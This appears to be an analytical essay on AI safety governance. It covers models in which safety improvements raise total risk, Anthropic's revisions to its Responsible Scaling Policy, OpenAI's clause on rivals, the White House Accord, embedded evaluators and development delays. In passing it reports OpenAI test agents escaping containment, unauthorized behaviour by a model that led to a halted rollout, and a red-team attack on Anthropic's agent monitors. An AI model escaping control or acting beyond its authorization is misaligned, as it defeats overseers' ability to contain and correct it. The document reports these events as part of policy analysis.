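### When can better safety raise total risk?

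In some models, a safety improvement makes disaster more likely overall. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two rival states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level after each period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, from level 2, deploy a less capable version that it understands better. Deploying the more capable version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins safely.

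As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each state gets 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is enmity. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, and one state starts at level 2 and its rival at level 1. The less capable version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster for a state at level 2. The states change their behavior when the most capable version's danger crosses thresholds near 17 and 20 percent. Solving the example on either side of those thresholds gives the overall risk.

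| Chance of disaster when a state deploys the most capable version it can | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the less capable version. | 3.7% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the less capable version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most capable one. | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most capable version. | 17.1% |
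| 10% | Both always deploy the most capable version. | 10.7% |

Cutting the risk from the most capable version from 22 to 16 percent more than quadruples the overall risk, which starts at 3.7 percent. Once both states are deploying that version, further safety improvements lower the overall risk. But even if they make it as safe as the less capable version, at 5 percent, the overall risk stays above 5 percent.

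Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for two states tied at level 2, provided that the less capable version has an intermediate chance of failing to win and a low enough risk of disaster. The overall risk is constant when the danger of the most capable version is at or above a threshold. Just below that threshold, the overall risk jumps, and it then declines as the technology becomes safer. For an uneven race like the one in the table, they rely on numerical calculations, which show the same pattern over a wide range of inputs. They assume throughout that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

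In this model, lower enmity between states either helps or makes no difference. But it also makes a safety improvement more likely to backfire, because states with little enmity tend to hold back, and a modest improvement can tempt them to stop holding back. Bitter rivals may already be deploying the most dangerous version, in which case making it safer reduces risk.

Safety gains can backfire this way even without all-or-nothing choices or competition. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, companies keep developing until the danger, λ, outweighs the growth in profit from going further. Profit growth starts at a rate of 2 and declines as the technology advances, so with constant danger they stop at time ln(2/λ). By then, the total chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−λ ln(2/λ)). Halving λ from 1.5 to 0.75 raises this chance from 35 to 52 percent because the companies go much further.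 Cutting λ to 0.1 instead lowers it to 26 percent. A monopolist would stop at the same point as competing companies. The extra risk may be worth it to the company, which gets the additional profit, but not to outsiders, who share only the danger.

Safety improvements can also undermine pacing that was already working. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier example, safeguards that cut the danger of racing from 0.9 to 0.4 would push that danger below the lower cutoff, so the companies could no longer sustain permanent pacing. They faced no risk while pacing at the safety threshold. If they instead raced indefinitely, a disaster would eventually be certain, even with the safeguards.

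Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and co-authors, in which companies choose along a continuous range between safety and performance. In this model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. Total risk can rise only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the winner depends on performance in a particular way. The post calls these assumptions restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". That judgment is about the continuous model, so it does not rule out the jumps that Stafford and colleagues found.

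In all these models, a safety measure can backfire only if developers are currently declining a more dangerous option. Companies already moving at close to full speed have few such options left. Accordingly, Modeling Cooperation finds that safety improvements always reduce risk when companies are at the limit of performance. Gan's table shows a small effect in the same direction, with the share of the gain lost falling from 34 to 29 percent when companies reach the 95 percent ceiling. Backfiring is a greater concern in decisions about a specific system. If a company is withholding a model because its safeguards are poor, mediocre safeguards could be enough for it to release the model.

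The effect of a safety measure also depends on which companies it applies to. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably promote safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can reduce safety. Suitably strong rules for both companies can improve safety and performance together, because each company can then count on the other's effort. The harm comes from rules that leave out the general-purpose developer, and regulators can fix that without limiting how fast either company moves.

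### Evidence from roads and racetracks

Researchers in other fields call this offsetting "risk compensation" or the "Peltzman effect". The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously (Trammell 2024, *Notes on risk compensation*). Trammell also points to stock-car racing as a field where researchers have studied the effect relatively carefully.

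Later evidence does not support a general rule that people cancel out safety improvements. Hedlund's 2000 review, summarized in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), concluded that risk compensation happens in some settings and not in others. It depends on whether people notice the safety measure, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a reason to change their behavior, and how much control they have over the situation. Modeling Cooperation says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets but does not eliminate it.

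By Hedlund's criteria, AI developers seem more likely to compensate than ordinary drivers. They build many of the safeguards and test how well they work. They also set their own pace and have a strong commercial reason to speed up. A frontier company that moves faster might gain leadership of an industry and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, while a speeding driver saves a few minutes and risks personal injury. Developers should compensate less for safeguards that outsiders add without their knowledge, such as better screening of orders for dangerous DNA.

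None of this evidence shows what percentage of a safety gain survives in frontier AI. Studies of risk compensation deal almost entirely with personal injury and health, and *Notes on risk compensation* takes no position on whether the effect is large or small for AI. A direct test would check whether improved safeguards lead developers to train or release models sooner than they otherwise would have. That is hard to establish while capability, investment and competition are also changing.

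## Do voluntary commitments hold when they become costly?

Gan's calculations assume that a safety measure stays in force once developers adopt it. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment at any time, and it has the most reason to do so when the commitment begins to slow it down.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of whether voluntary commitments hold. When Anthropic published it in September 2023, no other company had a similar framework. The policy's central promise was to stop training new models if safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, before its models reached the capability levels where it expected safeguards to be hardest to build.

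### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level described a set of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that a model with them would need. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

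Anthropic had to have safeguards against model theft ready before training a model at that level. It had to have safeguards on the model's use ready before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff. If capabilities outpaced safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

The policy also required Anthropic to test a model whenever the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in computing power away from the danger point, so that training would not pass that point between tests. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

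Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. It would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and when AI could help to prevent it.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its public response to the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic described its protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable feature.

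But the company's board could amend the policy at any time, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic had to publish any change before acting on it. So Anthropic was strictly committed to following the policy while it was in force, but much less committed to keeping it in force.

### How the early commitments fared

Anthropic largely kept its level 3 commitment, the first to become burdensome. In May 2025 the company switched on its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its newest models added little to the risk of chemical or biological weapons. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material.

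Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the work it took to make Anthropic's models harder to misuse. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same classifiers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something very much like the policy. He is not a neutral source, since he works at Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, but his account is specific and he admits to doubts about whether the result justified the effort.

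The security half of level 3 is a more doubtful success, because Anthropic met the standard partly by narrowing it. According to Karnofsky, some people thought the company was aiming to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model. Others thought it was aiming for a lower standard, which he thinks it would probably meet even without its most ambitious new controls. In the same month that it activated level 3, Anthropic settled the question by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. It reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right.

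Something similar happened in October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It reported small lapses in its update log (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk. It then revised the policy, lengthening the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin on the grounds that nobody could yet measure it reliably.

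Each of these changes has a sensible explanation, since rushing tests makes them worse. But the company set the rule, judged its own compliance, and then changed the rule where it had fallen short.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 3.0 rewrite, was still introduced as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer includes that language.

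| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No general duty to pause |
| Existing level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic maintains or improves them, whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by states | Expected of Anthropic at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
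| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic makes a case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | No such case required, and the next threshold is higher |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular schedule | Every three to six months |
| Plans for future safety work | Safeguards tied to each level | A public list of goals, none of them binding |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. For example, a developer whose AI could automate top-level research should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

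Anthropic mostly added disclosure requirements. Its Risk Reports must cover all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the danger. If it argues partly that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to press for regulation. The board and the Trust must both approve such a report.

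Outside review is a weaker part of the package. Version 3.0 required it only when a report both covered a model able to speed up AI research dramatically and left out information an independent researcher would need. Anthropic said it was already running trial reviews, but it had not committed to continuing them for less capable models.

Anthropic lists its goals for future work in a document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. By April 2026 it had met two of them: launching ambitious research projects on security, and finishing an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. These are real steps, but launching a project is easier than succeeding at it, and Anthropic has since replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

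Anthropic removed one safety obligation just as it was about to apply. Under the old policy, the company had to produce a formal safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did much of the work that the old rule would have required.

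### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.0 does keep some promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They depend on Anthropic's position in the race.

If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

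None of this covers a close race with at least one careless competitor. Yet the pressure to cut corners is greatest in such a race, and Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the rewrite.

The payoff table for companies A and B helps show what changed. Suppose a company that breaks a public promise to be careful loses *R* points from the damage to its reputation. If its rival is careful, the company gets 8 by keeping the promise and 10 − *R* by breaking it, so it keeps the promise when *R* is above 2. If its rival rushes, the company gets 1 by keeping the promise and 4 − *R* by breaking it, so it keeps the promise only when *R* is above 3. A company with *R* = 2.5 will therefore stay careful only as long as its rival does. The 2023 policy called for care in both cases, and the appendix calls for it only when the rival is careful or far behind.

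A conditional promise can still be useful if each company can tell whether its rival is holding back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. But Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which scenario it is in.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others went ahead with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

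In Gan's model, a lone slowdown still lowers the danger, although by much less than a common rule would. A lone pause makes the world less safe only if the safety research and influence that the careful company gives up would have reduced the danger by more than the pause does. Anthropic asserts this but estimates neither effect.

Anthropic (2026) also drew on experience to explain the new version, reporting that the capability thresholds had turned out to be much blurrier than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade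 governments and rivals to act, but evidence this unclear persuades few people, and the political climate in Washington had also turned toward competitiveness and growth.

Karnofsky argues that the old promise was doing harm. The next levels were widely understood to require protection against attacks by states. He saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by limiting the models' use so severely that it would amount to a pause. Staff therefore knew that declaring a model over the line could badly damage the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he felt the pressure and wanted it gone.

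A company that enforces a safety rule on itself has a serious conflict of interest. The people who decide whether a danger threshold has been crossed also bear the penalty, so a harsher penalty, such as a required pause, gives them a stronger motive to decide that it hasn't. Removing the pause requirement makes it easier for Anthropic to report danger honestly, but its findings also matter less, because a Risk Report can now conclude that the danger is high without obliging Anthropic to stop. Independent testers could have addressed the conflict of interest while leaving the pause in place, although few organizations were ready to do the testing.

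Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would work as a warning. While the evidence is unclear, he expects outsiders would see it as a false alarm and some companies just behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity. For this reason he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint. He thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can specify them well enough in advance to make a sound commitment.

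He would instead set a goal that is "ambitious but achievable". He compares this to running a 5K, where a runner does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly because employees knew that leadership had publicly declared a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it, and the threat of a pause added little. Level 3 gives this view only limited support, because Anthropic built those safeguards while the threat was still in the policy.

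### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many critics had understood the pause as a firm commitment by Anthropic, some because its employees had described it that way. They objected that people had relied on it when deciding whether to trust the company or work there. They argued that if Anthropic could drop the commitment when it became inconvenient, it had never been a commitment.

Karnofsky accepts part of this. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that. He also maintains that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. He wanted such policies to focus companies on safety work, give regulators tested practices to build on, and create more agreement about the risks. He never considered a voluntary pause a core goal.

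The policy texts support him better for 2024 than for 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, trace how the wording changed. The 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency. The second version, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic put this much wider exception in a footnote. Anyone who had read only the main text, or only the 2023 version, would have had good reason to think the promise was firmer than it was.

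Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so the change was not a violation. But it abandoned something it had encouraged people to count on, and critics mainly object to that.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause, as promised, and fall behind. It could formally keep the promise but invoke the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

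They still see drawbacks. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report of high risk will not have the same effect. Other companies may cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own frameworks without adding any new disclosure. Above all, they think Anthropic should be pushing much harder for regulation, given its own reasoning that only collective action can solve the problem. Karnofsky himself agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies.

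### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes, some of which strengthen oversight. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Since July Anthropic has had to disclose, at least in general terms, each passage it removes from the public version of a report.

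In another April revision, Anthropic responded to readers of version 3.0 by clarifying that it remained free to pause in situations that the appendix does not cover, and added that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This creates no new duty, but it leaves room for decisions like the delay to training that Anthropic announced in November 2026, which was not a response to any rival's behavior.

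Other changes narrow the policy. Anthropic used to guarantee all staff with regular clearance the complete, unredacted Risk Reports. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, while staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. But employees are among the few people who can spot a misleading report, so guaranteeing the full version to fewer of them is a real loss.

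The most important revision may be to the threshold for automated AI research, because crossing it can trigger both outside review and the promises in the appendix. Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall rate of progress. If progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI tools, and the tools kept it at that former speed, AI would be doubling the speed of research without crossing the threshold, because the overall rate had not risen. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. Even so, a company could depend heavily on AI researchers without crossing it.

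### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI has also made its safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with High capability in a dangerous area such as biology or cybersecurity. A model with Critical capability, the top level, also needs such safeguards during development.

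A section on "marginal risk" covers what OpenAI may do if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes the policy as "we may adjust our requirements". If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it may relax its own safeguards against the same danger. It may do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

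Fortune (2025) reported that this sentence drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The worry is understandable, but the conditions rule out the simplest downward spiral. If two companies both had this clause, each could weaken its safeguards only while remaining stricter than the other, which is impossible for both at once. A single careless competitor that had made no such promise could still lower the standard for everyone else, though not quite to its own level.

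The condition about overall risk is less reassuring than it looks. If a careless rival's model already gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, OpenAI could argue that weakening its own filter would add almost no risk. Every other developer could argue the same, but they would all be ignoring that the rival might later fix its model, lose users, or withdraw it. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy blocked this reasoning by leaving other companies' models out of the comparison. At OpenAI, the group that reviews safeguards has to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models even in ordinary decisions.

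OpenAI's current policy sets a high standard that the company may lower if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's sets a more modest standard that the company will raise if rivals are careful or Anthropic is well ahead. OpenAI's approach is better for safety if the company seldom uses the exception, because then the high standard normally applies. Anthropic's is easier to verify, since the company has little to gain by secretly departing from a standard it already meets.

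OpenAI's framework has also faced a difficult test. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. This evidence and the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. In a separate statement, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under the framework.

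OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep quiet, so the disclosure is evidence that a company will sometimes report an inconvenient result. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI decides for itself what "sufficiently minimize" means, and in 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Anthropic had likewise left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined, and both companies were most precise about the duties they could already meet.

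### The White House Accord

Six companies made similar promises at the same time in the White House Accord of September 29, 2026. Much of the accord depends on words such as "believe" and "should", and it has no penalties for a company that does nothing.

Consumer-protection law might fill a little of that gap. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an outside audit that never took place would risk legal action. It is much harder to show that a company deceived anyone by stating what the industry should do, and harder still to use the law to make the company act on an auditor's findings.

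The administration has since made the Accord more concrete. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will apply them.

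There is still a reasonable case for the Accord. A deadline is easy to check, and a company that misses it will stand out against five competitors that met it. Because all six accept the same costs, none loses ground to the others by complying. Auditors may also find problems that a company's own staff have missed or played down. The case against the Accord is that acting on an auditor's bad findings costs much more than hiring the auditor. The Accord lets each company decide whether to act on those findings and, as Gan's analysis implies, does not change the reward for speed.

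### Which promises survive

Anthropic has mostly kept promises that its own staff could fulfill and whose burden it could estimate. Building classifiers was hard, but the company could see how to do it and could keep selling its models meanwhile. The burden of the promises it dropped had no clear upper limit. A pause would have lasted until the company solved problems it did not know how to solve, and how far it fell behind would have depended on its rivals.

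Timing also mattered. In 2023, promising to pause at some future level required no immediate sacrifice from Anthropic and earned it credit for caution. As its models approached that level, the sacrifice became real, and the people who understood it best also had the power to rewrite the policy. A company in this position rarely has to break its promise, because it can amend it in advance and give its reasons. This will usually damage its reputation less than an open violation. In the payoff table, the right to amend lowers *R*.

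Companies' promises to publish information have lasted better than their promises to stop development. They are easier to keep, and outsiders quickly notice a missing report. But a company can keep them without slowing development at all.

Voluntary commitments may help most with safeguards that companies have the means to adopt but have neglected. Setting a public goal can lead a large organization to do work it would otherwise put off, and that work can prevent real harm. Commitments are least dependable when safety requires a company to give up its competitive position, unless its rivals are visibly doing the same.

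## Can one company's restraint change what its rivals do?

A company finds it easier to hold back when its rivals do the same, so a careful company has good reason to want its rivals to copy it. Anthropic hopes to bring this about through its "race to the top" strategy. As Amodei describes it, Anthropic adopts a safety practice first and shows that a company can afford it, and market forces then push other companies to follow. He distinguishes this from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

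Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

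Amodei's experience is the only evidence for the claim about hiring, but employees do have some influence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers are a less reliable source of pressure for safety, because they can't easily judge catastrophic risks.

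### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By 2025 twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta published its framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic.

Meta may have published its safety framework because of a promise to governments rather than because of Anthropic's example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta published just before that deadline. Anthropic may still deserve some credit, since its policy gave governments an example of what to ask for.

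A company can also make the same promise as its rivals but keep it less fully. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored AI companies on eight commitments the companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose points. Even so, the gap suggests that OpenAI's example did not lead the others to match it.

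A company that feels pressure to match its rivals can also copy their exceptions. OpenAI published its clause on rivals six months after Anthropic adopted a similar exception, though OpenAI may have arrived at the idea independently.

Outside organizations also spread practices between companies. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies may be more willing to join a study that puts their competitors under the same scrutiny than to follow a rival's good example.

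### What access did embedded evaluators get?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day, but it took much longer to settle what the promise meant.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, and worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, although it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

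Anthropic first chose Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

METR's later agreement with Anthropic is much closer to the original promise. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space, and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their reports and can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

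OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
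| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run. |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. |

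Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. None of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also called the arrangement a retreat from the pledge.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of an assessor's team. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent organization is suing OpenAI. But OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

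Anthropic's example probably explains why Altman made the promise so quickly, but it explains less about what OpenAI did afterward. OpenAI had let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face break-in over the summer, before either company promised embedded evaluators. On a ChinaTalk podcast in September, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that this incident had gotten people's attention after years of talk about extinction had failed to. By November OpenAI was also under legal pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company over loss of control of its AI, and that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

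### Holding back Mythos

A company that works with evaluators gives up some staff time and secrecy, but giving up a technical lead can be a much greater sacrifice. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote in October that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches.

Holding back a finished model is real restraint, but it mainly slows sales. The developer can still use the model in its own research, so the hold may not delay the next model. Keeping a model secure during the hold is also difficult. In April, Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorized group gained access to it the same day.

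OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra in September looks similar, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic, because OpenAI was responding to unauthorized behavior by its own model. The halt also did not keep OpenAI from the frontier for long. By early December, Mowshowitz described the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model in *AI #197* (2026).

### How much time does the November delay buy?

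Anthropic's delay to pretraining was different because it postponed development of a new model. Amodei said the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had already fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

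The AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result, using a model in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

A six-week delay can set Anthropic back by only a few days because it delayed one stage of training and continued its research. Losing 2.5 days out of 42 is like working at about 94 percent of the normal pace for six weeks. Anthropic also had strong models to work with in the meantime. It had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

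Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. Lifland estimates that if this wait applied throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would matter more than the pretraining delay, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

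Each 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work 30 percent faster. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take about 11 with the new one, so they lose about 3 days. They lose time again with every new model, so the total delay can eventually exceed 14 days. But these delays are still far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

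None of these estimates measures what Anthropic does with the time it gains by delaying. If it uses that time to improve security, and this stops a thief from copying the next model, the delay could reduce risk substantially even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. That benefit depends on how good the security work is, and rivals don't have to delay too.

### What rivals did

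Within 48 hours of Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed his call, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. But endorsing a slowdown does not slow development, and Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so Chinese leaders had reason to see the proposal as an attempt to hold them back.

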